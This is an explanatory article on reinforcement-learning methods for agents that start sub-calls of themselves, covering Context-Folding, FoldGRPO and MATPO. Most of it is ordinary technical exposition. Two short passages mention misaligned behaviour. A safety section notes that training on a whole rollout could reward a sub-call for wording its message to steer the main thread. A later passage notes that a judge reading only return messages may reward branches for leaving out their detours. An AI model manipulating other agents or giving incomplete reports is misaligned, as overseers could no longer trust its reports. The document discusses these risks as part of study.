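# Context folding and recursive self-calls: one agent or several in training?

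## How a model calls itself, and what is in question

Some language model systems handle a long task by starting further runs of the same model. The main thread, which is the run that receives the user's task, writes an instruction for part of the work and starts a new run, called a sub-call, to carry it out. The sub-call works separately and returns a short message, which is usually the only part of its work that reaches the main thread. Engineers first built such systems to keep long tasks manageable. Many now also train models to work this way with reinforcement learning, often using a single score for the final answer.

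A training method has to use that score to judge every piece of text the model wrote, including the text inside the sub-calls. One can think of the sub-calls either as separate agents, each with its own job and end point, or as stretches of one agent's work that sit in different places. The two descriptions sometimes lead to exactly the same training, but not always.

### How a context fills up

A language model reads and writes in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step it can draw only on its context. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the full sequence of tokens available to the model at that step: system instructions, the task, the model's own earlier output, and whatever its tools have returned. The context window is the maximum length of that sequence. The models compared in the paper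 have windows ranging from 200,000 tokens (Claude Opus 4.5) to 1.05 million (GPT 5.6 Sol); for scale, *War and Peace* is roughly 750,000 tokens long.

An agent can use up that space quickly. In the usual design, the model reasons a little, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and repeats. Each round adds the reasoning, the tool call and the result to the same context. A search may return several pages of which only one line matters, but all of them stay in the context. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's training runs on software projects, in which a single attempt lasts hours, takes hundreds of interactions and processes around a million tokens.

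Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. There is less agreement on whether long contexts also make models perform worse. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) treats "context rot", a sharp drop in performance as the context grows, as an established problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead attributes the decline of agents over long tasks to the number of dependent steps, and reports that limiting the context made the decline steeper.

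That last result fits poorly with the main experiment of Belcak and colleagues, who had two strong models compact their contexts often. Compaction replaces a long context with a summary, from which the same run continues. Across six sets of long tasks, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, with most settings close to no change. The results may differ partly because a strong model's own summary of its progress probably keeps more information than a crude cut does.

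### Keeping work out of the main thread

Compaction shortens the context after it has filled, whereas a sub-call keeps bulky material out of the main thread from the start. In the version that *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes, the main agent writes an instruction for the subtask, and the system opens a clean context containing only that instruction and a system prompt for the sub-agent. The sub-agent searches, reads and makes its mistakes in that context, and only its result goes back to the main agent.

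*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a "branch" tool, which opens a new context, and a "return" tool, which closes it. A branch starts with everything in the main thread so far instead of starting clean, so it needs less explanation. When the model calls "return", the system removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context and keeps only its closing message. In one example, a search for a research publication, four branches reduced a history of 107,000 tokens to 6,000 in the main thread.

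Splitting a task into separate runs can reduce how much text the model rereads. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each adding one unit of text, and the model rereads all earlier text at every step. It rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950 units in total. If the task is split into two runs of 50 steps, and the second run also rereads one unit handed over from the first at each step, the total is 1,225 + 1,225 + 50 = 2,500. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *When to Use Subagents* that cutting a task at a point where a single link joins the two halves never increases the total rereading. The proof assumes that someone knows in advance where to cut, and it does not account for compaction.

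Splitting a task in the wrong place lowers performance. Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods, none of which let sub-agents start further sub-agents. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, the single agent solved 76.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the multi-agent methods solved 67.5% to 71.5%. On AgentIF-OneDay, which consists of everyday assistant tasks, two of the three multi-agent methods beat the single agent, the better one by 12 points.

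Even before training, designers disagree about whether a subtask needs a second agent. *Spine* (2026), which presents a system for long coding tasks, argues against delegating only to isolate context, since the parent often just waits for the child's answer. Instead, it has the same agent finish the nested subtask, keep the result and resume its earlier work with the earlier context available. The two arrangements can look much alike from the outside, because both work through a subtask and return a short result.

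### Training on one final score

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on how well its attempts turn out. The model is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token given a context. A *rollout* is everything the policy produces in one attempt at one task, including sub-calls. An *outcome reward* is a single number for the whole rollout, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no separate scores for the steps in between.

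A success is much more informative on a task the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Training methods therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward the model would be expected to get, from the raw reward. The difference is the *advantage*. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model makes several attempts, and attempt *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, receives the advantage

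$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts and "std" is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Take four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successes get +1 and the failures −1. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The lone success then gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success pushes harder. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches the model nothing in that round.

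The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. An update therefore makes the useful and useless steps in that answer more likely or less likely together, and training favors useful habits only over many rollouts. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model. This works well, though it sounds crude. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers per question and rewarded correct final answers and use of a fixed output format. Average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

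Much of the text in an agent's context comes from its tools, and it would make no sense to train the model to produce a web page that a search engine returned. Sun and colleagues therefore mask these tokens, so the model reads them but the update applies only to tokens the model wrote. This rule is harder to apply to sub-calls, because the model writes the returned message in the sub-call, and the main thread then receives it much as it would receive a search result.

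### One rollout, three ways to train it

Suppose a user asks which of two bridges opened first. The main thread writes a plan, starts sub-call A to find one bridge's opening date and sub-call B to find the other's, then compares the dates and answers. The main thread generates 100 tokens. A generates 300 and B generates 600, including the short message each sends back. A checker then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This reward is the only score for all 1,000 tokens, which the model wrote in three different contexts.

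One way to train on this rollout is to treat A and B as *parts of one trajectory*, where a trajectory is whatever sequence of outputs and observations the method handles as a unit. The rollout gets one advantage, which all 1,000 tokens share. The software must still process the separate contexts as separate pieces, so that each token appears with the text the model could see when it wrote that token. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) calls copying one advantage to every piece "broadcasting" and describes it as widely adopted. Context-Folding also trains its branches as parts of one trajectory, with some extra penalties.

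Another way is to treat A and B as *agents with their own episodes*. An episode is the span over which a training method adds up reward before starting over. A's episode would begin with its instruction and end with its return message. Its reward would be local, meaning that it would depend on A's own assignment, such as whether A found the right date. A local reward needs its own baseline, and someone or something has to check the date.

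The remaining option is to treat A and B as *part of the environment*. The sub-calls run and the main thread uses their messages, but the update uses only the main thread's 100 tokens. It skips the sub-calls' 900 tokens, as it would skip the text of a web page. The sub-calls may still change, because if the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce all three runs, an update based on the main thread also changes the model that will do A's job next time, unless the developers run sub-calls on a frozen copy.

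The three treatments can give conflicting training signals on the same rollout. Suppose A returns the wrong year and B the right one, but the error is too small to change which bridge came first, so the final answer is correct and the reward is 1. Suppose also that other attempts at the question, and at each sub-call's assignment, had mixed results, so a success earns a positive advantage and a failure a negative one.

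| How the method treats A and B | Main thread, 100 tokens | Sub-call A, 300 tokens | Sub-call B, 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one trajectory | more likely | more likely | more likely |
| Agents with episodes of their own | more likely | less likely | more likely |
| Part of the environment | more likely | no direct update | no direct update |

Researchers' labels don't reliably show whether a method treats the model's calls as one agent or several in training. Sun and colleagues optimize the main thread and its branches together as a single trajectory, but say their method can also be read as a kind of multi-agent system in which a main agent hands subtasks to sub-agents. Wang and colleagues use "trajectory" for each unbroken line of model calls, so one attempt at a task yields several. Xu and colleagues call the pieces "sessions" and use "trajectory" only for the whole attempt.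 It is more informative to look at which tokens the update includes, which reward those tokens receive and what baseline the method subtracts.

### Why the choice might matter

The choice of treatment matters partly because it may change what the model learns. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that when many decisions share one final reward equally, each decision's contribution becomes harder to tell from noise as the record gets longer. Zhang offers this as an informal observation, without proof. It fits the bridge example, where A's mistake receives a reward because of one lucky success.

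Xu and colleagues tested a version of this worry by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer hard web-research questions. One variant broadcast the final advantage to every piece. The other adjusted the advantage for each piece by how much that piece had raised the model's own probability of giving the correct answer, and also accounted for the number of pieces in the rollout. With compaction, accuracy was 35.3% under broadcasting and 38.9% with the adjustments. With sub-agents, it was 31.4% and 32.5%, and a model trained without sub-agents scored 31.9% when allowed to use them. On 1,266 questions, gaps of about a point could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't settle how large the effect is in practice for sub-calls.

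How a method weights and selects the pieces of an attempt for training can matter too. Wang and colleagues note that if a method averages over all the pieces in a batch, many short side runs can together outweigh one long main run. Their system also caps the number of pieces each attempt contributes to training, at five by default, and selects the main agent's work first. Sub-agent work that is left out has still affected the reward, but the model is not updated on it. So one training run can treat some sub-calls as parts of the trajectory and others, in effect, as part of the environment. Alibaba used the system on its flagship model, Qwen 3.8 2.4T.

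The other reason comes from AI safety. Some proposals try to limit an AI system's concern to a single episode, so that it has no incentive to sacrifice reward now to gain influence later. These proposals depend on where an episode ends, which is not obvious for a sub-call. If A's episode ends when it returns its message, and its reward depends only on the date it found, then nothing the main thread does afterwards can affect that reward. If the episode is the whole rollout, training favors whatever in A's 300 tokens helped produce a rewarded final answer. That includes finding the right date, and could include wording the message to steer what the main thread does next.

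## Context-Folding: branches trained as parts of one trajectory

Context-Folding jointly trains a main thread and its sub-calls, called branches, using one final reward for the whole rollout. It also adds penalties that can make the training signal differ between branches. Sun and colleagues developed it at ByteDance and published it in October 2025 along with FoldGRPO, the variant of GRPO they train it with.

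### How a branch opens and closes

The model opens a branch by calling the "branch" tool with a label of three to five words and a prompt describing the subtask. A template message confirms that the branch exists. The model then works on the subtask with its ordinary tools, such as a search engine or a command line. When it finishes, it calls "return" with a message describing the outcome. The software restores the context to the turn where the model called "branch" and appends that message.

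In the bridge example, the main thread would write a plan and open branch A to find the first bridge's opening date. Branch A can read the user's question, the plan and its own prompt. It searches, finds a year and returns it in a message. The searches then disappear from the context, and the main thread continues with the plan and A's message. If it opens branch B for the second bridge, B can read the question, the plan and A's message, but not A's searches.

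A branch inherits the main thread's context up to the point where it opens, so it has the information needed to identify the purpose of its subtask and detect an earlier result that looks wrong. A sub-agent that starts from a clean context has this information only if its instruction includes it. The inherited text also leaves less room for the branch's own work. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, a branch that opens when the main thread holds 12,000 has about 20,000 left.

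Sun and colleagues write an attempt τ as a sequence of model outputs *a* and observations *o*, where an observation is whatever a tool sends back. In an ordinary agent, each output depends on the question *q* and the whole history before it. Context-Folding replaces that history with a shortened version:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i})\big)$$

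Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with weights θ, *T* is the number of steps, and τ<sub><*i*</sub> is everything before step *i*. The context manager 𝓕 is a fixed rule that deletes the inside of every finished branch. Suppose an attempt has ten steps, and the model opens branches at steps 2 and 5 and returns from them at steps 4 and 8. After step 10, the main thread's context contains the question and

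$$a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4, a_5, o_8, a_9, o_9, a_{10}, o_{10}$$

Folding removes the model's work at steps 3, 6 and 7, along with the two "return" calls, *a*<sub>4</sub> and *a*<sub>8</sub>. The messages from those calls remain in the observations *o*<sub>4</sub> and *o*<sub>8</sub>.

This notation also determines how training handles a branch's return message. The message counts as model output in the branch, where the model writes it, and as an observation in the main thread, where the model reads it. Since the update skips observations, it applies to the message only in the branch.

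Folding takes little compute. Language model software stores its intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed in a key-value cache. When a branch returns, the software rolls this cache back to the point where the branch opened. The text before that point hasn't changed, so the model can reuse the stored calculations instead of processing the text again.

The model alternates between two states. In the *planning state*, it works in the main thread, where it divides up the task and decides when to open a branch. The setup discourages it from using tools there that return a lot of text. In the *execution state*, it works inside a branch and cannot open another, so the depth never exceeds 1. Sun and colleagues chose this limit to keep the structure simple and leave deeper folding to future work.

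### One objective for all the pieces

FoldGRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts for each task and gives rollout *i* a reward *R<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0. It then adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over tasks and sampled groups, *N* is the total number of tokens in the group's rollouts, and Â<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the advantage of token *t* in rollout *i*. The ratio ρ<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Both probabilities are conditioned on the folded context, which is the text the model had available when it generated the token. The ratio is set to zero for tokens that came from a tool.

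The second ratio, written with a bar, is the first ratio clipped, which Sun and colleagues do at 0.8 and 1.28. Clipping limits how far one round of training can push a token's probability. Once a token with a positive advantage is 1.28 times as likely as before, increasing its probability further doesn't raise the objective. For a token with a negative advantage, the same limit applies when its probability has fallen to 0.8 times its former value.

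The sum covers the main thread and all the branches, and it gives every model-written token the same weight. In the bridge rollout, 900 of the 1,000 trained tokens are in the two branches, so most of the update comes from them.

The training code stores the main thread and each branch as separate sequences, so a rollout with four branches becomes five sequences. In slides about the method, Sun and colleagues call each branch "a separate trajectory", although in the paper they use "trajectory" for the whole rollout. According to the slides, all the sequences from one rollout share its reward, and the group mean is computed over rollouts. A rollout with nine branches therefore counts once toward the baseline, just like a rollout with none.

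### Penalties inside a successful rollout

Sun and colleagues found that the final reward alone did not teach the model to fold well. The model did too much work in the main thread and used up its context. It also tended to continue with the rest of the task inside a branch after finishing the subtask. FoldGRPO therefore adds a penalty *Q<sub>i,t</sub>* to the reward of particular tokens.

When the main thread grows past half the context limit, the *unfolded token penalty* gives −1 to every main-thread token except those in turns that open a branch. The *out-of-scope penalty* gives −0.2 to every token in a branch that did work outside its assignment. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judges this by comparing the branch's prompt with its return message. The *failure penalty* gives −1 to every token in a turn whose tool call failed. All other tokens get a penalty of zero.

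The advantage of a token is then

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{S_{i,t}-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S_{i,t} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ R_i + Q_{i,t})\big)$$

Here *S<sub>i,t</sub>* is the token's score, which is its reward plus its penalty, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards without penalties, so a penalty on one branch doesn't change the advantage of tokens outside it.

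In a group of eight rollouts where four succeed, the mean and standard deviation of their scores are both 0.5. An ordinary token in a successful rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. If a branch in that rollout goes out of scope, the branch's score falls to 0.8 and its tokens get (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.6.

| Tokens | Penalty | Advantage in a success | Advantage in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | +1 | −1 |
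| Branch that went out of scope | −0.2 | +0.6 | −1 |
| Turn with a failed tool call | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Overlong main thread, except turns that open a branch | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The penalties make no difference in a failed rollout, because its reward is already 0 and the clip raises any negative score back to 0. Every token therefore gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, including tokens in branches that did their work well. Suppose an attempt fails because search results filled up the main thread. Without the clip, the main-thread tokens would get −3 and the branch tokens −1, which would at least help indicate the cause.

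The effect of an out-of-scope penalty also depends on how hard the task is. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, an out-of-scope branch in that rollout still gets an advantage of about +2.04, compared with +2.65 for ordinary tokens. If seven in eight succeed, an out-of-scope branch in a successful rollout gets −0.23, compared with +0.38 for ordinary tokens. Training therefore encourages out-of-scope branches in successful rollouts when the success rate is below 80% and discourages them when it is higher.

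These penalties depend on how the model divides up its work, not on whether a branch returned the right result. Suppose again that branch A returns the wrong year but the final answer is still correct. Branch B, which can read A's message, finds its own date and then rechecks A's. If the judge counts the recheck as outside B's assignment, B's tokens get +0.6 in a half-successful group while A's get the full +1, so training reinforces the branch that made the mistake more strongly.

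The judge can also miss parts of a branch's work, because it sees only what the branch reports. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Meta that uses the same clipped advantage but assesses each search and document request separately, because a report can leave out work or credit it to the wrong step. A judge that relies on return messages may even reward a branch for omitting its detours, though neither paper reports testing for this.

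FoldGRPO therefore doesn't train on outcome reward alone, and two branches of the same rollout can receive different advantages. The out-of-scope penalty works like a small local reward because it depends on the branch's own assignment. But a branch has no baseline of its own, and it receives no credit for completing its assigned task well if the rollout fails.

### Results with a 36-billion-parameter model

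Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight ByteDance model, for 50 steps with eight rollouts per task. The context limit was 32,768 tokens, and each attempt could open up to ten branches, for a theoretical total of 327,680 tokens. They tested the model on two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus contains hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and they used 680 of these questions for training and 150 for testing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, with unit tests to check each repair.

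The paper compares the folding agent with two others based on the same model. The ReAct agent keeps its whole history in one context. The summary agent compacts its context whenever it fills up, at most ten times. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with one attempt per task.

| Agent | Context limit | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32K | none | 28.6 | 43.6 |
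| ReAct | 32K | GRPO | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| ReAct | 327K | none | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| ReAct | 327K | GRPO | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summary | 32K × 10 | none | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Summary | 32K × 10 | GRPO | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 32K × 10 | none | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folding | 32K × 10 | GRPO | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding | 32K × 10 | FoldGRPO | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Most of the folding agent's improvement came without the penalties. On BrowseComp-Plus, it solved 63 of the 150 questions before training, 85 after plain GRPO and 93 after FoldGRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding numbers were 246, 282 and 290 out of 500. Giving the same advantage to the main thread and all its branches was thus enough for a large gain, and the penalties added eight more solved tasks on each benchmark. With one attempt per task, a difference of eight could be chance. (The paper's text puts the BrowseComp-Plus difference at 7.7 percentage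 points, but its own table gives 5.3.)

Folding's lead over the long-context agent is smaller than the headline suggests. After training, folding solved 12 more research questions than ReAct with a 327,000-token limit, but only three more software problems. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, renames the training method FoldPO and makes the more modest claim that folding matches the baselines with a context up to ten times smaller. Folding has a much clearer advantage over agents with the same context limit, scoring 62.0% against 44.6% on BrowseComp-Plus.

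Sun and colleagues also measured how training changed the agent's behavior. In the next table, "finished" is the share of attempts that the agent completed within the context limit, and "in scope" is the share of branches that kept to their subtask.

| Benchmark | Training | Finished | Main-thread tokens | In scope | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | none | 80.6% | 12,195 | 77.4% | 3.51 |
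| BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO | 73.8% | 22,285 | 76.2% | 3.88 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | FoldGRPO | 93.5% | 7,752 | 89.5% | 4.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified | none | 78.1% | 47,475 | 47.3% | 3.05 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GRPO | 61.2% | 48,908 | 41.9% | 3.80 |
| SWE-bench Verified | FoldGRPO | 96.2% | 8,885 | 75.4% | 5.90 |

Plain GRPO made the model better at the tasks but worse at managing its context. It finished fewer attempts, and on BrowseComp-Plus its main thread nearly doubled in length. FoldGRPO reversed both trends. Its penalties directly target main-thread length and scope, so these figures mainly show that the penalties worked as intended. The main-thread lengths for software are hard to reconcile with a 32,768-token limit.

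FoldGRPO's penalties may have helped the agent solve more research questions mostly by getting it to finish more attempts. If unfinished attempts score zero, the agent trained with plain GRPO was right in about 77% of the attempts it finished, and the one trained with FoldGRPO in about 66%. The additional finished attempts probably include harder questions, so the lower rate doesn't mean the penalties made the agent's research worse.

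Training with FoldGRPO also raised the agent's tool calls per research question from 12.9 to 19.2. When the researchers combined 50 easy questions into one task and removed the branch limit, the agent opened 32.6 branches on average, although it had never used more than ten in training.

### What happened with smaller models

Li and colleagues reran the folding agent to compare it with their own system, TreeFlex, which lets a model go back to saved points in its earlier work. They used the code the Context-Folding researchers released, which may differ from the code behind the original results. On BrowseComp-Plus, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model under the same 32,768-token limit and averaged eight attempts per test question. The trained folding agent reached 42.8% and the trained ReAct agent 41.5%, a difference of 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues had found a difference of 17.4 points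 between those two agents.

The smaller model probably had less to gain because it seldom ran out of context. In a sample of attempts from late in training, the ReAct agent's median peak context was about 25,500 tokens. Raising its limit to 254,000 tokens improved accuracy by only 1.2 points, whereas the 36-billion-parameter model had gained 9.4 points from a similar change. The rerun used a stricter answer checker, so the scores themselves are not directly comparable.

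On software tasks, the agent hardly folded at all. With the released prompt, a 9-billion-parameter model opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 attempts, and 96% of its attempts ended at the context limit. This is a serious problem for FoldGRPO, whose penalties are designed for a model that already branches. The released code penalizes every turn of a successful rollout that has no branches and, by default, sets the rollout's reward to zero. For this run, Li and colleagues switched off the unfolded-token and out-of-scope penalties, which would have removed nearly all of the training signal.

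Training then raised the share of solved problems from 31.7% to 43.3%, mostly because the agent finished within the limit more often. Changing the prompt helped more. When told to split each repair into a series of small branches, each with one checkable result, the untrained model solved 49.5%. Training with that prompt lowered the figure to 45.2%. Li and colleagues point to a mismatch between training and testing. In training, a repair earned a reward only if the main agent formally finished, while the test also counted repairs it had left in place without finishing. After training, more attempts ended with both a formal finish and a working repair, but far fewer unfinished attempts left a working repair.

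Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that appears in the rollouts. The 36-billion-parameter model already opened about three branches per attempt before training, so FoldGRPO could compare good and bad uses of branches. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it had almost no branches to compare until the prompt changed.

### One trajectory and a multi-agent system

Sun and colleagues optimize the main thread and its branches as one trajectory, but they also interpret Context-Folding as a multi-agent system. They identify three differences from popular multi-agent systems. The main agent creates its sub-agents as it goes instead of choosing from a predefined set, all the agents share the same opening context, and they take turns, so the main agent waits while a branch works.

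The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different things. The multi-agent description covers how the system divides its work while it runs, and it would fit equally well if each branch had its own reward. The single-trajectory description is closer to what training does. Every token the model wrote enters one objective, the main reward comes from the final answer, and the baseline compares whole rollouts. Of the penalties, only the one for leaving scope depends on a branch's own assignment. MATPO, which trains a planner and its workers within one model, starts from the multi-agent description instead.

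The model's own summaries change what it sees later, and treating everything as one trajectory hides this complication. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) object in *FoldAct* that existing folding methods overlook this effect and train a summary like any other action.

Sun and colleagues also tried removing one of their three differences by letting several branches run at the same time. With the same training setup, the parallel version solved 92 of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus test questions (61.33%), one fewer than the version that runs one branch at a time. It ran about 2.3 branches in parallel on average and read 110 web pages instead of 80. The extra reading may not have helped because these questions tend to require following one lead after another. The researchers suggest that parallel branches could be more useful for tasks that involve gathering many separate facts.

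## MATPO: planner and workers as several agents in one model

In October 2025, the same month that Sun and colleagues published Context-Folding, Mo, Li and colleagues at MiroMind AI described a very similar system as a team of agents. In *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, they train a *planner* (the main thread) and *workers* (its sub-calls), which all run on the same weights and differ only in what their contexts contain. They call this arrangement "multi-agent-in-one-model" and the training method MATPO.

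If each role had its own model, a planner and *K* kinds of worker would need *K* + 1 models running side by side during training. Mo and colleagues chose a single model partly to avoid this. They also wanted to know whether a model benefits from experience in more than one role.

### What each role can see

The planner's system prompt lists one tool, which takes a description of a subtask and starts a worker. The worker's system prompt lists two tools, one for searching Google and one for fetching the text of a web page. The planner therefore can't search the web, and a worker can't start other workers, so the depth is 1. The two prompts are otherwise nearly identical, including the closing line, which describes the model as "a task-solving agent".

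A worker starts with its system prompt, its subtask and a recap of the user's question. It does not see the planner's reasoning or earlier workers' results unless the planner copies them into the subtask. In the bridge example, worker B's context includes the user's request to compare two opening dates, but not the date A found. A Context-Folding branch in B's place could read A's message.

When a worker finishes, the software prompts it to stop using tools and write a report, which is all the planner receives from it. The report has four headings: conclusion, supporting information, observations and contribution to the main task. Under the last heading, the worker explains how its result helps and what the planner should consider doing next. If the worker's context has no room for the report, the software deletes the worker's latest messages until the report fits, which could remove its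 most recent findings.

### One gradient term for each piece

Mo and colleagues derive their training method from the probability of a whole rollout. Training tries to increase the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts τ of the rollout's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)$$

The gradient ∇*J* is the direction in which to change the weights θ so that *J* rises fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

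$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The training software can estimate this average by sampling rollouts. For each one it needs the reward and the gradient of the rollout's log-probability.

In the bridge rollout, the model writes 1,000 tokens: 100 as the planner, 300 as A and 600 as B. Call the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>1000</sub>, and let *c<sub>k</sub>* be the text the model could see when it wrote *y<sub>k</sub>*. For one of A's tokens, *c<sub>k</sub>* contains A's prompt, A's subtask and A's work so far, but none of the planner's reasoning. The tools also contribute outputs *s<sub>m</sub>*, each in response to a call *u<sub>m</sub>*. The probability of the whole rollout is the product of all these steps:

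$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{1000} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)\ \times\ \prod_m P_{\text{tool}}(s_m \mid u_m)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\sum_{k \in \text{planner}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)}_{100 \text{ terms}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \in A} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)}_{300 \text{ terms}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \in B} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)}_{600 \text{ terms}}$$

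The tool outputs have dropped out of the sum. Given a search query, the page that Google returns doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of the page's log-probability is zero. The query remains in the sum because the model wrote it.

Messages between the pieces also add nothing to the total log-probability. Once A has written its report, the software copies it into the planner's context with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The report is therefore counted only once, among A's tokens, and the wording of the subtask only once, among the planner's.

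The reward multiplies all three sums. Subtracting a fixed baseline *b* from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. GRPO estimates the baseline from the group of attempts and rescales the result, but the three sums still share one factor. The derivation doesn't depend on whether A and B count as agents, so the formula would be the same if we called all 1,000 tokens the work of a single agent that moves between contexts.

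*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), another paper on planners and workers, presents a competing training method called SHARP. Like MATPO, it splits the probability into a planner part and worker parts. It concludes that training can optimize the whole process "as a single trajectory".

Whether the planner and workers share weights matters more than whether they are called one agent or several. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) studied cooperating agents that have separate parameters and receive the same reward. They proved that if each agent follows the gradient for its own parameters, the combined update is identical to the one a central learner would make for the whole team. The gradient for agent B's parameters has no term for agent A's actions. In MATPO, all three sums apply to the same weights, so what the model learns from A's searches also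 changes how it plans.

### From one answer to every worker's advantage

For each question, the software starts eight planner attempts. Whenever a planner calls for a worker, the software runs the worker's rollout inside the planner's. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then judges whether the planner's final answer matches the known one. The software computes an advantage for each planner by comparing its reward with those of the other seven, and gives the same advantage to that planner's workers. It then updates the model on all the planner and worker rollouts in one batch, skipping the system prompts, the user's question and the tool outputs.

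Written token by token, the objective to maximize is

$$J_{\text{MATPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}\big(\rho_{i,k}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon\big)\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

*G* and the probability ratio ρ<sub>*i,k*</sub> have the same meaning as in FoldGRPO, and ε sets the clipping limits. *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt *i* across all its pieces, and Â<sub>*i*</sub> is the attempt's advantage. (The paper has "min" in front of the expected reward where it should have "max", and its multi-agent formula turns the ratio upside down. It also adds up a whole piece's ratios before clipping, which would push almost every piece out of range. These are evidently slips.)

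MATPO gives every piece and token in a rollout the same advantage, so it belongs in the "parts of one trajectory" row of the earlier table, despite its name. Although FoldGRPO's rollout is described as one trajectory, FoldGRPO distinguishes more between sub-calls than MATPO does, because its penalties can lower the advantage of a single branch.

MATPO's reward also includes a format score for well-formed tool calls. The reward is 0.9 times the accuracy, which is 1 or 0, plus 0.1 times the format score. Half of the format score comes from the planner's calls and half from the average over its workers. Suppose all of the planner's and A's calls work, but only 60% of B's do. The workers average 80%, the format score is 0.9, and a correct attempt gets a reward of 0.99 instead of 1. B's failed calls therefore also lower the reward for the planner and A.

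That hundredth can matter a lot when every attempt succeeds. Suppose seven of the eight attempts earn 1 and the one with B's failed calls earns 0.99. The mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the formula gives the 0.99 attempt an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. Training would then discourage everything in a correct attempt, including A's flawless search, because of a few malformed calls by B. If the reward could only be 1 or 0, all eight advantages would be zero.

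The paper also says in one place that MATPO normalizes rewards across *G* × (*T* + 1) rollouts, where *T* is the number of workers per planner. Each worker would then count separately toward the mean, which gives the same result as averaging over planners only if every attempt uses the same number of workers. The paper's description of its software averages over planners alone. The code release, *MATPO* (2025), contains both descriptions but explicitly states that workers receive the same advantage as their planner.

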